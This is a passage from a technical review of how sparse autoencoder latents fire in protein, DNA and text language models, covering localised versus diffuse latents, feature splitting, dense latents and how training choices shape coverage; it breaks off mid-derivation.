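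Even with better sampling, someone still has to look at the examples. Neuronpedia, a public site with a page for each latent of many text autoencoders, shows explanations beside activating examples, but *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that users must decide which of the thousands of pages to check. The paper's tool compares explanations from three language models and directs users to doubtful cases. It distinguishes latents that fire on unrelated examples from latents whose explanation has missed a shared topic or tone. These two kinds of latent can look much the same in a display of highlighted words.

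### What a figure should state

A reader can avoid most of these mistakes if the caption gives four things:

- the activation that counts as 1, and the set of proteins that this value comes from
- any threshold below which the figure leaves residues blank
- how the researchers chose the sequences, for example the top ten or a random sample of those in which the latent fires
- the latent's coverage in each sequence, before any threshold

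A caption for latent B might read: "Latent B in a protein chosen at random from the 9,000 in which it is active. Activations are scaled so that 1 is the latent's maximum in the reference set, and no threshold is applied. The latent is active at 285 of the 300 residues, with values of about 0.05."

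## Why do some latents fire at only a few positions?

A latent may fire at only a few residues because its concept applies to a single residue, because it detects one type of amino acid, because it is one of several latents that each cover part of a larger region, or because it marks a place such as the start of the chain. A bar plot can look much the same in all four cases, but they differ in how much the protein model had to learn for the latent to exist.

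### A concept at a single residue

Nudix hydrolases are enzymes that break down nucleotides and similar molecules. They share a motif of about 23 residues, the Nudix box, which holds the metal ions required for the reaction. In the smallest ESM-2 model, Simon and Zou found a latent, f/939, that fires at just one conserved, metal-binding residue in this box.

All but one of the proteins on which f/939 fires strongly have a Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. In the exception, the residues around the firing position closely resemble a labelled Nudix box, and InterPro lists a Nudix motif for the protein, so Swiss-Prot is probably missing a label. Reviewers on PREreview asked whether an ordinary search for similar sequences would have found the missing label just as well. The answer affects how useful the latent is to annotators, but not what it detects.

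Scoring every residue separately would make f/939 look poor, because it fires at one residue in 23 and so has a recall of about 4%. Simon and Zou avoid this by counting precision over residues and recall over whole labelled regions:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{active residues inside a labelled region}}{\text{all active residues}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{labelled regions with an active residue}}{\text{all labelled regions}}.$$

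A latent that fires in every Nudix box and nowhere else scores 1 on both precision and recall, whether it fires at one residue in each box or at all 23. A high score therefore doesn't show how many of the residues the latent fires at. The count of 2,548 latents in one layer, against 46 neurons, uses this scoring rule and includes every latent whose F1 with some concept is above 0.5 in two separate sets of proteins. The review *From conservation scores to language models* gives 2,309 latents for the same comparison, possibly from a later version of the work.

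### Latents that detect a token

Some latents respond to the amino acid itself. Simon and Zou's three best glycine latents have F1 scores of 0.995, 0.990 and 0.86. The coverage of such a latent depends on how common its amino acid is. Glycine makes up about 7% of the residues in Swiss-Prot, so a perfect glycine latent would fire at about 21 residues in a 300-residue protein. Tryptophan makes up about 1%, so a tryptophan latent would fire at about three. In a single protein, the tryptophan latent would look as localised as invented latent A, but it would fire in most proteins, whereas A fires in one family.

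DNA has only four letters, so a latent for a single letter covers much more of the sequence than it would in a protein. Guan, He and Zhang (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, trained an autoencoder with 8,192 latents on HyenaDNA-small-32k, a small model of the human genome that reads one nucleotide at a time. Along a 500-nucleotide stretch of chromosome 14, the peaks of latent f/357 line up with the cytosines. About a fifth of the human genome is cytosine, so a perfect cytosine latent would fire at around 100 of 500 positions, even though each peak would be only one nucleotide wide.

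Guan and colleagues found nucleotide latents with high precision but varying recall. A cytosine latent with low recall fires almost only at cytosines but misses many of them. Its firing may also depend on the surrounding sequence, or other latents may fire at the cytosines it misses.

### One domain, several latents

Setlur and colleagues drew four latents on a single protein. All four have the same database label, "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain", but each fires on a different part of the domain. On proteins where the latents fire together, 80.6% of the comparisons showed no overlap.

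For each of the four latents, Setlur and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the active residues from 44 descriptors, mostly of the shape of the protein's backbone. They then compared how heavily each classifier relied on each descriptor, and report a median cosine similarity of 0.25 between the four. This compares the classifiers, not the latents' decoder directions, and means that mostly different descriptors predict where the latents fire.

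They count two latents with the same label as distinguishable if this cosine is below 0.5, which was true of 77.5% of the latents that shared a label in layer 4. This standard is fairly lenient because many of the descriptors measure similar things, so two classifiers could rely on different measures of curvature and still pick out the same residues. The lack of overlap between the four latents is better evidence that they divide the domain, although it too depends on the cut-off for an active residue.

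Simon and Zou found a similar division among three latents that have similar decoder directions and fire at the binding site of kinases. One fires on the helix and strand just before the site's catalytic loop, and the other two fire at separate spots near the loop. The three respond to much the same proteins, since each reaches an activation above 0.8 on the proteins that most activate the other two.

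Latents with similar directions can also differ in which proteins they fire on, rather than in which positions. In another such group, all three latents fire on beta barrels, barrel-shaped folds common in bacterial outer membranes. One is almost perfectly specific to a single class of barrel, with an F1 of 0.998. The other two also fire on other barrels, and their F1 scores for that class are 0.793 and 0.611.

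### Why a larger dictionary splits latents

When this kind of division appears as the dictionary grows, researchers call it feature splitting. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, recounts a well-known example from text models. A small autoencoder had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A larger one had separate latents that fired on the digits, the letters and the stretches that encode ordinary text.

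Splitting pays because of the sparsity penalty. Suppose a protein domain has three segments, and the model's vector at each residue in segment $j$ is

$$x = d + s_j,$$

where $d$ is common to the whole domain and $s_j$ is specific to the segment. Let $d$, $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ all have length 1 and be perpendicular to one another. An autoencoder whose decoder columns have length 1 could represent the domain in several ways:

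| Latents for the domain | Active at each residue | Sum of activations | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| one broad latent, for $d$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| one broad latent and three segment latents | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| three narrow latents, one for each $d + s_j$ | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

If the dictionary can have only one latent for this domain, a broad latent leaves less error than one that covers a single segment. If it can have three, narrow latents, one per segment, reconstruct every vector exactly. Adding a broad latent to these three gives an equally good reconstruction but raises the sum of activations from 1.41 to 2. TopK doesn't penalise this sum, but the narrow latents alone use only one of the 64 places at each residue, while adding the broad latent uses two. The best solution therefore has no latent for the domain as a whole, even though the model's vectors contain a direction for it.

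Dorrell proves a general version of this for the L1 penalty. An optimal dictionary never contains a latent that fires only when another one is active, unless the two have the same direction. For example, it can't have separate latents for "labrador" and "dog", because every labrador is a dog. In an autoencoder trained on GPT-2 small, an early text model, Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of latents and found no violations on text of the kind used in training. The proof concerns firing at the same token, so a specific beta-barrel latent can coexist with general ones if it sometimes fires at residues where they don't.

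A broad latent can also have gaps where more specific latents fire instead, which researchers call absorption. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a latent for numbers that stops firing on dates and percentages once these have latents of their own. In a protein, a latent for a whole domain could stop firing wherever a more specific latent fired, and its remaining activations might look like several short motifs.

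In theory, latents can keep splitting as the dictionary gets wider. Dorrell shows that the dictionary can keep improving until it has a separate latent for every direction in which the data lie. Such a latent might fire at only one residue in the dataset and stand for nothing more general. Current protein autoencoders are far from this limit. Setlur and colleagues, for example, trained theirs with 10,240 latents on about 12 million residues, which is more than 1,000 residues per latent.

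*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) offers evidence from text models that splitting depends on the method. The paper compares methods that build dictionaries from a model's activations with one that breaks down the model's weights. The activation-based methods used more entries as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 32,000, while the weight-based method used between 6,500 and 7,000 components however many were available. Some of the extra latents may still represent real concepts that the smaller dictionary had no room for.

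### Is the ATPase domain a case of splitting?

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines a broad latent as split if narrower latents together fire on roughly the same inputs as it did, with almost no overlap between them. The four ATPase latents largely meet the condition on overlap. Showing that they meet the other condition would require a smaller autoencoder with one latent that covers the whole domain. Setlur and colleagues tried dictionaries of 2,560 to 20,480 latents when they chose their settings, but the four latents all come from a dictionary of 10,240. ESM-2 may never have had a single direction for this domain, in which case the four latents would not be the result of a split.

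Adams and colleagues found that the mix of activation patterns stayed stable in larger dictionaries, which also counts against splitting by position as a general explanation. This stability fits better with latents that split between groups of proteins, like the beta-barrel latents.

### Latents tied to a place in the chain

Some biological signals occur at a fixed place in the sequence. Many proteins that a cell exports begin with a signal peptide, a stretch of roughly 20 residues that directs the protein out of the cell. A latent for signal peptides would fire near the start of the chain (the N-terminus) in every protein that has such a peptide.

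Setlur and colleagues tested latents against 22 simple rules about position, such as "the first five residues", "the last 20 residues" and "the middle third". They found a significant association for 62% of latents in layer 2, 79% in layer 4 and 71% in layer 6. This does not show that most latents detect position, because a latent for a domain that usually lies in the middle third of its proteins would pass the test even if it would also fire on that domain elsewhere. A significant association can also be weak.

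Nearly all proteins start with methionine, so a latent that fires at the first residue could be tied to the position, the amino acid or both. Checking whether it also fires on methionines further along the chain would help to separate these explanations.

ESM-2 also adds a marker before the first residue and another after the last. Simon and Zou left both out of their training data, so none of their latents were learned to represent the markers. An autoencoder trained with the markers included could easily learn a latent for the start marker, since the same token begins every input. In a 300-residue protein, that latent would fire at one of 302 positions and carry no information about the protein. But researchers also use the model's vector at the start marker as a summary of the whole protein, so another latent could fire only there and identify a protein family.

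### What remains when the weights are shuffled

The shuffled-weight control described earlier helps show which latents depend on what ESM-2 has learned. Simon and Zou shuffled the values within each weight matrix and bias vector, which keeps the architecture and the values themselves but destroys their arrangement. They tried six settings for the new autoencoders at each layer and repeated the entire evaluation.

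The biological concepts disappeared, but hundreds of amino-acid latents survived, probably because a scrambled model still assigns each type of amino acid its own fixed starting vector. Each layer adds its update to this vector, so an autoencoder can still group positions by amino acid even though the model contains no knowledge of proteins.

A sharply localised latent therefore need not reflect anything the model learned. A tryptophan latent, which fires strongly at three positions in a typical protein, could come from an untrained model. Latents for longer patterns could arise in a similar way. The toy model in *weird features in protein llms the gram lens* uses random vectors for six-residue runs, and an autoencoder trained on it could have latents for particular runs, which would look like motif detectors.

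The control does not show that all localised latents are trivial, because latents like f/939, which match an annotated motif, disappeared in it along with the rest of the biological concepts. Simon and Zou also found substantially more concepts in the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 than in the smallest version, as one would expect if these latents depend on learning.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar test on Pythia, a family of text models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent, then used it to judge which highlighted tokens had activated the latent. In many settings, especially with the larger models, latents from randomised models scored about as well as latents from trained ones. The explanations were accurate because the latents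 were simple, with most firing on only one or a few words or pieces of words.

Heap and colleagues measured this simplicity with entropy. If $p_t$ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token type $t$ in its top examples, then

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t.$$

A latent that fires on only one type of token has an entropy of 0. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, while in the randomised models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

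Entropy would work less well for proteins. The metal-binding residues of the Nudix box are usually glutamates, so f/939 probably has an entropy close to 0, just like a latent that fires on every glutamate. Recall separates the two better, because a glutamate latent fires at nearly all the glutamates in a protein, while f/939 fires only at the one in the Nudix box.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting values during training. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. A good score for a latent's explanation is therefore weak evidence that the latent's direction matters to the model.

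### Context behind a single residue

The position where a latent fires shows where the autoencoder can read a piece of information, but not how much of the protein that information is about. For f/939 to fire at only one glutamate, the vector at that position must differ from those at the other glutamates, and the difference can only come from the surrounding sequence.

A direct way to test this dependence is to change one residue and watch the latent at others. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* does this with missense variants, which replace one amino acid with another. The study trained autoencoders on ESM-2's vectors for unmutated proteins and matched latents to annotations such as "ATP binding site". It then counted the positions where a variant lowered such a latent's activation. A single substitution could do this at several positions, including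 ones where the amino acid had not changed. The more positions it affected, the more function the protein lost in laboratory experiments.

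## Why do other latents fire along the whole sequence?

A latent may fire at most positions because its property holds at most positions, because attention has copied a fact about the whole sequence into every vector, or because the model keeps a signal needed for every prediction. In all three cases, the diffuse pattern is already in the model's vectors before fitting the autoencoder adds any artefacts.

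### A property that holds almost everywhere

Some parts of proteins, called intrinsically disordered regions, have no stable fold. According to *Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (Liu, Ibarraran and colleagues, 2026), they make up roughly 30% of the residues in human proteins. Adams and colleagues found a latent in ESM-2 that responds to such regions across many unrelated protein families.

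A latent that fired at every disordered residue would have a corpus density of about 30% in human proteins. Its coverage of each protein would be the share of that protein that is disordered, from near 100% in a protein with no stable fold to almost nothing in a compact enzyme.

The model still has to identify which residues are disordered. Adams and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict local structure from the latents. In layer 4, the latent that contributed most to a prediction of "disordered" simply fired near the start of the chain, where many proteins are disordered. In most layers, the predictions relied mainly on latents that fire on disordered regions themselves.

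A latent that covers a disordered region could also be responding to the region's amino acid composition. These regions are rich in proline and serine and poor in many of the hydrophobic amino acids that hold a fold together. Scrambling the sequence helps separate the two explanations because it keeps the amino acids but destroys their order. Liu and colleagues scrambled disordered regions they had designed for particular cell compartments, then used a separate model to predict where each would go. For four of the six compartments, the predictions depended largely on residue order. For stress granules and P-bodies, composition accounted for part of the score. The same test would also work for a latent. If the latent fires just as widely on the scrambled protein, it is probably responding to composition.

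The same study trained an autoencoder on disordered residues only. Every residue in that dataset is disordered, so the autoencoder can represent disorder with its constant offset, without a latent. The latents most associated with particular functions responded to short patterns, such as the repeated phenylalanine-glycine pairs of nuclear pore proteins. A property is therefore most likely to produce a diffuse latent when it holds along whole sequences but differs between them.

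### A fact that attention copies to every residue

Family membership is a fact about the whole protein, but the evidence for it may be in a few residues. Attention can take the fact from those residues to all the others. For residue $i$, an attention head gives every residue $j$ a score $c_{ij}$, converts the scores to weights that add up to 1, and adds a weighted mixture to the vector:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{c_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{c_{ik}}}, \qquad x_i' = x_i + \sum_j w_{ij}\, v_j.$$

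Here $v_j$ is the information that residue $j$ passes on.

Suppose a 300-residue protein has two residues that identify its family. For these two, $v_j$ is a vector $f$ of length 1 that stands for the family, and for the other 298 it is zero. Every residue in the chain gives the two informative residues a score of $c$ and all others a score of 0. Each of the 300 vectors then gains the following multiple of $f$:

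$$\frac{2e^{c}}{2e^{c} + 298}.$$

| Score $c$ of the two informative residues | Amount of $f$ added at every residue |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.95 |

With a score of 8, a latent that detects $f$ fires strongly at all 300 residues. In a protein without the two informative residues, there is no $f$ to copy and the latent does not fire, so it behaves like invented latent C. With a score of 2, the latent still fires everywhere in the family, but only at about 0.05, the level of invented latent B. The mechanism is the same in both cases, but attention picks out the informative residues more sharply when the score is higher.

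Training may favour such copying because knowing a protein's family helps the model fill in a hidden residue almost anywhere in the chain. Related proteins tend to have similar amino acids at matching positions.

ESM-2 can copy a fact to both earlier and later positions, while models that read from left to right, such as Evo 2 and most text models, can only copy it forward. In these models, if the evidence first appears a third of the way through a sequence, a latent for the copied fact can cover at most the remaining two-thirds.

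Evo 2 provides some evidence that models represent information about the whole sequence at many positions. In *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2*, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire sampled stretches of 4,000 nucleotides from more than 2,400 bacterial species. They averaged Evo 2's vectors for each species, using only the second half of each stretch so that the model had enough context. From a ten-dimensional part of these averages, they could predict the evolutionary distance between two species with a correlation of 0.98, or about 0.9 for groups of species left out of the fitting. Signals specific to one gene would mostly cancel in the average, so the signal that remains is probably present across much of the genome.

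Evo 2 might identify the species and copy the result forward, but it might also respond to the local mix of nucleotides at each position. The second explanation is plausible because bacterial species differ in how often they use each short combination of nucleotides, and these frequencies alone predicted the ten-dimensional signal with a correlation of about 0.9. Averaging over positions cannot distinguish the two explanations, but splicing a short piece of another species' DNA into a sequence could. A copied species label should persist for a while into the foreign piece, whereas a response to local composition should change with it.

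### Why copying need not make a latent diffuse

Many latents for whole-protein facts are localised. *RumiFold* (2026) describes a language model trained to fold proteins, and autoencoders of 16,384 latents for the protein information the model reads. The developers compared the latents with 562 annotations of residues and 8,714 annotations of whole proteins. In the autoencoder for the final model, 13.7% of the latents matched an annotation well enough to get a label. Most of these detect a family or domain by firing on a few residues of each member.

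This is evidence that latents with a family label are usually localised. The 86% of latents without a label could still include many diffuse ones.

*RumiFold*'s result fits the earlier example of a three-segment domain, where narrow latents gave a lower training loss than a broad one. Even if attention adds the same $f$ to every vector, an autoencoder may learn several latents that each combine $f$ with local information, and none that fires along the whole chain.

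In other cases there may have been little copying to begin with. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) looked for latents that identify the J gene, one of the gene segments that cells join to make an antibody. The study treats J gene identity as a property of the whole sequence, but the best latents fired in the J domain, the part that this gene encodes. Nearly all the evidence for the gene's identity is in that domain, and the information may be of little use at other positions.

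### A signal that every prediction needs

Position in the sentence helps a text model predict the next word, because a full stop becomes more likely as the sentence goes on. Every token has such a position, so the model may store it along the same direction in every token's vector.

Dorrell found latents of GPT-2 small that depend on position in this way. One, from an autoencoder trained on layer 8, fires on 6–38% of tokens at the first 40 positions of a text and almost never after that. Dorrell also applied this autoencoder, unchanged, to vectors from other layers. On layer 6, the same latent fired on all of the first 40 tokens. A different latent fired on 9–22% of late tokens at layer 8 and on at least 99% of tokens beyond position 40 at layer 4. The autoencoder reconstructs these other layers poorly, so the figures do not describe its normal behaviour. But they suggest that the position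 signal is present at all of these tokens, and that a modest change in its strength can make a latent that fires intermittently fire without gaps.

A protein model may have something similar. *Weird Features in Protein LLMs* reports that in ESM-C, two residues in a long helix have less similar vectors the further apart they are. One explanation is that each vector is the sum of a helix part and a part that changes gradually with position, and an autoencoder could plausibly separate the two. Another is that the directions that represent a helix rotate slowly along the chain. In that case, a latent with a fixed direction would fade out partway along the helix, and it would take several latents, one after another, to cover the whole helix. The post doesn't test which explanation is right.

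### Dense latents in a text model

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed evidence on these causes in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They studied Gemma 2 2B, an open text model from Google, using the common 10% cut-off for dense latents. Many researchers had suspected that these latents were a by-product of training the autoencoder, and some had added penalties to remove them.

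To test this suspicion, Sun and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the vectors of layer 25 and found the subspace spanned by its dense latents, meaning every direction that some mixture of those latents can produce. They then set this part of each vector to zero and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of non-dense latents. They ran the experiment with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

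The new autoencoders learned almost no dense latents after the dense subspace was removed, but about as many as before after the control removal. If training produced dense latents regardless of the data, new ones should have appeared in both cases. Sun and colleagues also found that the number of dense latents settles early in training, so longer training does not remove them.

The control matches the number of latents but probably not their share of the reconstruction, since a latent that fires on a third of tokens usually contributes far more than one that fires on a thousandth. The experiment therefore shows that dense latents depend on particular directions in Gemma's vectors, but not that each direction stands for a concept. Training settings also affect how many dense latents appear. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), autoencoders for GPT-2 small learned many more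 of them once $k$ reached the hundreds.

### Two latents for one signal

Most dense latents come in antipodal pairs, meaning pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation cannot be negative, so the autoencoder needs two latents, one for each sign, to represent a signal that takes both positive and negative values.

Sun and colleagues measure this with an antipodality score. If $e_i$ and $d_i$ are the encoder and decoder directions of latent $i$, the score is

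$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(e_i, e_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j).$$

For a perfectly opposite pair, both cosines are −1, so the score, which is their product, is 1. Two unrelated latents have cosines near 0 and so score near 0. Two identical latents would also score 1, but Sun and colleagues checked the cosines separately and found that high scores came only from opposite directions. Most dense latents scored above 0.9, especially those active on more than 30% of tokens. The trend also held in GPT-2 and for two types of autoencoder.

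When a pair of latents splits one signal by sign, the coverage of each latent understates how widely the signal is spread. Suppose a signal is positive at 180 residues of a 300-residue protein and negative at the other 120. One latent covers 60% of the protein and the other covers 40%. Neither would count as a "whole" latent under the 80% rule of Adams and colleagues, although the model uses the signal at every residue. The score for finding such pairs uses only the autoencoder's weights, so a researcher could check a protein autoencoder for them without biological labels.

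### Six classes of dense latent

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma Scope, a public set of autoencoders for Gemma, into six classes, each with an automatic test.

| Class | What the latents track | Test | Where they occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | rank correlation with that distance stronger than 0.4 | sentence and paragraph mostly before layer 10, text in all parts of the model |
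| Context-binding | whichever topic is current | more than 75% of changes under steering go the right way | middle layers |
| Nullspace | directions with little direct effect on the next token | more than 0.2 of the encoder direction in the ten least influential output directions | last layers |
| Alphabet | the first letter of the next token | at least 90 of the 100 tokens they most promote, or most suppress, share a first character | dense only in the last layer |
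| Meaningful-word | whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | an AUC above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect | early layers |
| Principal component | the direction in which the vectors vary most | cosine above 0.75 with that direction | across layers |

Meaningful-word latents are dense because a large share of the words in any text are nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. Verbs alone predicted their firing less well than all four classes together. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) found that classifiers could recover a token's part of speech about equally well from the latents of every layer sampled, although different latents carried the information in different layers. So when meaningful-word latents disappear from the later layers, the information probably remains in less dense latents.

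Position latents carry this kind of running signal. When Sun and colleagues inserted line breaks mid-paragraph, the latents that track paragraphs did not respond, so they seem to follow real changes of paragraph and not just the newline character.

Nullspace latents also carry a running signal, but it is very hard to see from the tokens where they fire. Gemma computes a score for each possible next token from its final vector, and some directions of that vector barely affect the scores. Before computing the scores, the model rescales the vector according to its overall size, so a large component in one of these directions shrinks everything else. This evens out the scores and makes the model less confident.

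Sun and colleagues tested this by removing the component along each of several nullspace latents and measuring the entropy of the output, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. Some of these latents affected entropy much more than 50 randomly chosen latents did. When the researchers held the rescaling fixed, the effect of the strongest pair mostly disappeared, which supports the explanation. Other nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy, and their role is unknown. At layer 25, nullspace latents make up 40% of dense latents.

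Alphabet latents make up another 20% there. One of them promotes or suppresses tokens that start with R, such as "RI" and "getR", and is active on 16% of tokens. The layer has 114 alphabet latents, but only 21 pass the 10% cut-off. Some of the rest respond to narrower sets of tokens, such as those starting with "br", and fire on 0.6% of tokens. They function in much the same way as the dense alphabet latents, so the cut-off is not a natural boundary.

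The principal-component latents are the least informative class. In a typical layer, one pair of latents pointing in opposite directions reconstructs most of the direction of greatest variance, and the pair remains when the autoencoder's size or sparsity changes. Nobody has found a clear meaning for these latents.

The six classes cover less than half of the dense latents. Sun and colleagues suspect some of the others are noisy mixtures of several sparse concepts. They also point out that when two signals are present at nearly every token, an autoencoder can represent them with two mixtures just as efficiently as with one latent per signal. The dense latents may then span the subspace of those signals without any one of them matching a signal the model uses.

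### Latents whose topic changes with the text

Context-binding latents are the closest match in text to a copied fact about the whole sequence, but they have no fixed topic. In the middle layers of Gemma, some dense latents fire on long runs of tokens about one subject. In one text, the first latent of a pair in layer 12 fired on facts about casinos and the second on the search for a buyer. In another text, they fired on healthcare and press conferences, respectively.

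Sun and colleagues used steering to find out whether such latents influence what Gemma writes. The experiment had these steps:

1. Give Gemma a text of at least 400 tokens, and collect the phrases in it on which each latent of a pair fires for five or more tokens in a row.
2. Let Gemma continue the text normally. Then have it continue the text twice more, each time replacing its component along the pair's shared line with a strong push towards one of the two latents.
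3. Ask another language model whether each continuation is closer to the first latent's phrases, closer to the second's, or unclear.

When steering changed the judgement, the change went in the intended direction 81.5% of the time for one pair in layer 13 and 76.5% of the time for one in layer 12. If steering did nothing useful, both figures would be about 50%.

To test whether the topics were specific to each text, the continuations were judged again using phrases on which the same latents had fired in other texts. For the 11 pairs with the best steering results, the share of "unclear" judgements was 2–5% with phrases from the same text and 53–80% with phrases from other texts. For the pair that fired on casinos and healthcare, the share rose from 4.3% to 71.1%.

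Sun and colleagues suggest that the latents work like a register, a slot that holds whatever topic is current. In Gemma, the pair would then indicate which of two topics in this text is active, without determining what the topics are. Alternatively, each latent might have one constant meaning that is too abstract for the judge to recognise across texts. Explanations written by a language model are consistent with both possibilities. When given five examples from the same text, it wrote specific descriptions, such as references to a particular series of novels. When given five from different texts, it wrote vague ones, such as "lists or enumerations of related items or concepts".

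Steering brought up the specific subjects of each text, which supports the register explanation. Repeating the comparison with ordinary latents that have a known, fixed meaning would strengthen the evidence. For those latents, phrases from other texts should still match the continuations, so the share of unclear judgements should rise much less.

A register in a protein model would be easy to misread. It might fire along most of a kinase and most of a transport protein, but mark a different distinction in each. A biologist who saw only the kinases could reasonably call it a kinase latent. The family test would show that label to be wrong, but not that the latent has a consistent role within each protein.

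### From early layers to late ones

Dense latents follow the structure of the text in Gemma's early layers, its topics in the middle layers, and the model's upcoming output in the last layers. The number of dense latents is stable through most of the model and rises in the last two layers. Sun and colleagues also compared the subspaces that dense latents span in different layers. For this comparison, they counted only latents active on more than 20% of tokens. Layers 0–4 largely share one subspace and layers 10–22 share another, while the last few layers differ sharply from both.

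Adams and colleagues found more long activations in ESM-2's early layers and more short ones in its late layers. A model's last layers can have shorter activations and still have more dense latents, because density is the share of tokens a latent fires on, not the length of each run. An alphabet latent, for example, is dense because it fires on 16% of tokens, but those tokens are probably scattered through the text in very short runs. By the rules of Adams and colleagues, it would probably be a "point" latent.

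### What carries over to proteins

A latent for a single protein family fires in far fewer than 10% of proteins, so it cannot be dense in the corpus even if it fires on every residue of each family member. Only B of the three invented latents is dense, so Sun and colleagues' results are not evidence about C.

The cut-off also includes latents that are not diffuse. For example, an alphabet latent that fires on 16% of tokens is inactive at most positions of a typical text. The cytosine latents that Guan and colleagues found in DNA could also pass the cut-off.

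Several of the six classes have no obvious counterpart in proteins. Proteins have no sentences or paragraphs, and they have only 20 standard amino acids, whereas a text model has many tokens for each initial letter. The more general mechanisms could still apply: a protein model could encode position, adjust its confidence, or store a fact about the whole chain in every vector. Its autoencoder would need two latents for any such signal that changes sign.

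There seems to be no published test yet of whether the widespread latents come from the model or from the autoencoder. The closest work measures how well latents match annotations, which does not settle the question. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, compares Evo 2's latents with its raw vectors on 55 tests of genomic concepts, and the latents did better on 42. Training the autoencoder on longer stretches of DNA also improved the matches, as one might expect if some latents depend on distant context.

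The retraining experiment could answer that for a protein model if researchers selected latents by their coverage in the proteins where they fire. Selecting by corpus density instead would find latents like B but miss those like C. Researchers would then remove the subspace that the selected latents span and check whether a new autoencoder still learns latents that cover whole chains.

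## How much of the spread comes from how the autoencoder was trained?

Two autoencoders trained on the same protein model can turn one signal into latents with very different coverage. The simplest case is a single latent under an L1 penalty. Suppose the model's vector at a residue contains a signal of strength $c$ along the latent's direction, which has length 1 and is perpendicular to every other latent's. If the latent's activation there is $a$, it contributes

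$$(c - a)^2 + \lambda a, \qquad a \ge 0$$

to the loss. The derivative, $-2(c-a) + \lambda$, is zero at $a = c - \lambda/2$. Activations cannot be negative, so the best value is

$$a = \max\left(c - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\ 0\right).$$

The penalty lowers every activation by $\lambda/2$, an effect known as shrinkage, and removes any signal weaker than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a signal of 0.05 at 285 residues, like the one behind invented latent B, is removed at all of them. A signal of 0.9 at the same residues, as in C, falls to 0.8. The uneven latent, with 0.9 at two residues and 0.01 at 283 others, stays active only at the first two, so its coverage drops from 95% to 0.67%.

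A signal that the penalty removes may still matter to the model. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) changed the vectors of text models in random directions and found that the size of a change correlated only weakly with its effect on the model's loss. The effect varied by up to three orders of magnitude depending on the direction.

### Thresholds and TopK

Other sparsity rules treat the same signals differently. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* describes JumpReLU autoencoders, which set activations below a positive threshold to zero and pass those above it through without shrinkage. TopK keeps the $k$ strongest activations at each residue instead of applying a fixed threshold, so even a weak activation takes one of the $k$ places if fewer than $k$ latents are stronger.

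| Signal in the model's vectors | L1, $\lambda = 0.2$ | JumpReLU, threshold 0.1 | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 at 285 residues | none | none | 0.05 wherever a place is free |
| 0.9 at 285 residues | 0.8 at 285 | 0.9 at 285 | 0.9 wherever a place is free |
| 0.9 at 2 residues, 0.01 at 283 | 0.8 at 2 | 0.9 at 2 | 0.9 at 2, and 0.01 wherever a place is free |

Under TopK, a faint signal that is present along the whole chain can look patchy because its latent is cut off at residues where many other latents are more active, so the gaps don't show that the signal is absent there. Setlur and colleagues use an L1 penalty and Adams and colleagues use TopK, so their latents could differ in coverage even where ESM-2 has the same signal.

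It is less clear how much the choice of rule matters in practice. In a discussion of *JumpReLU SAEs Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, one of the developers of JumpReLU guessed that an L1 penalty would get rid of the very frequently active latents that JumpReLU produces, but had not checked.

### Too few latents for the concepts

A latent can also fire too widely because two concepts share it. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show how this happens in a toy model. Each input vector is $0$, $f_1$, $f_2$ or $f_1 + f_2$, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that stand for two concepts. Concept 1 is present in 25% of the vectors. They train an autoencoder with one latent on these vectors and vary how often concept 2 occurs.

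| When concept 2 is present | Direction the latent learns | Does a stronger L1 penalty help? |
|---|---|---|
| in 20% of vectors, independently of concept 1 | $f_1$ | not needed |
| in 20% of vectors with concept 1, never without it | $f_1$ plus some $f_2$ | no |
| in 20% of vectors with concept 1, 10% of those without | $f_1$ plus some $f_2$ | yes |
| in 10% of vectors with concept 1, 20% of those without | $f_1$ minus some $f_2$ | no |

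Ideally the latent would represent concept 1 and ignore concept 2. It mixes them because that lowers the reconstruction error. Take the second row, and let the latent's direction be $\ell = \cos\theta\, f_1 + \sin\theta\, f_2$. If the autoencoder encodes and decodes along $\ell$, the error on a vector $x$ is $\lVert x \rVert^2 - (\ell \cdot x)^2$, so the best direction maximises the average of $(\ell \cdot x)^2$. Over the vectors that contain concept 1, this is

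$$0.8\cos^2\theta + 0.2(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2,$$

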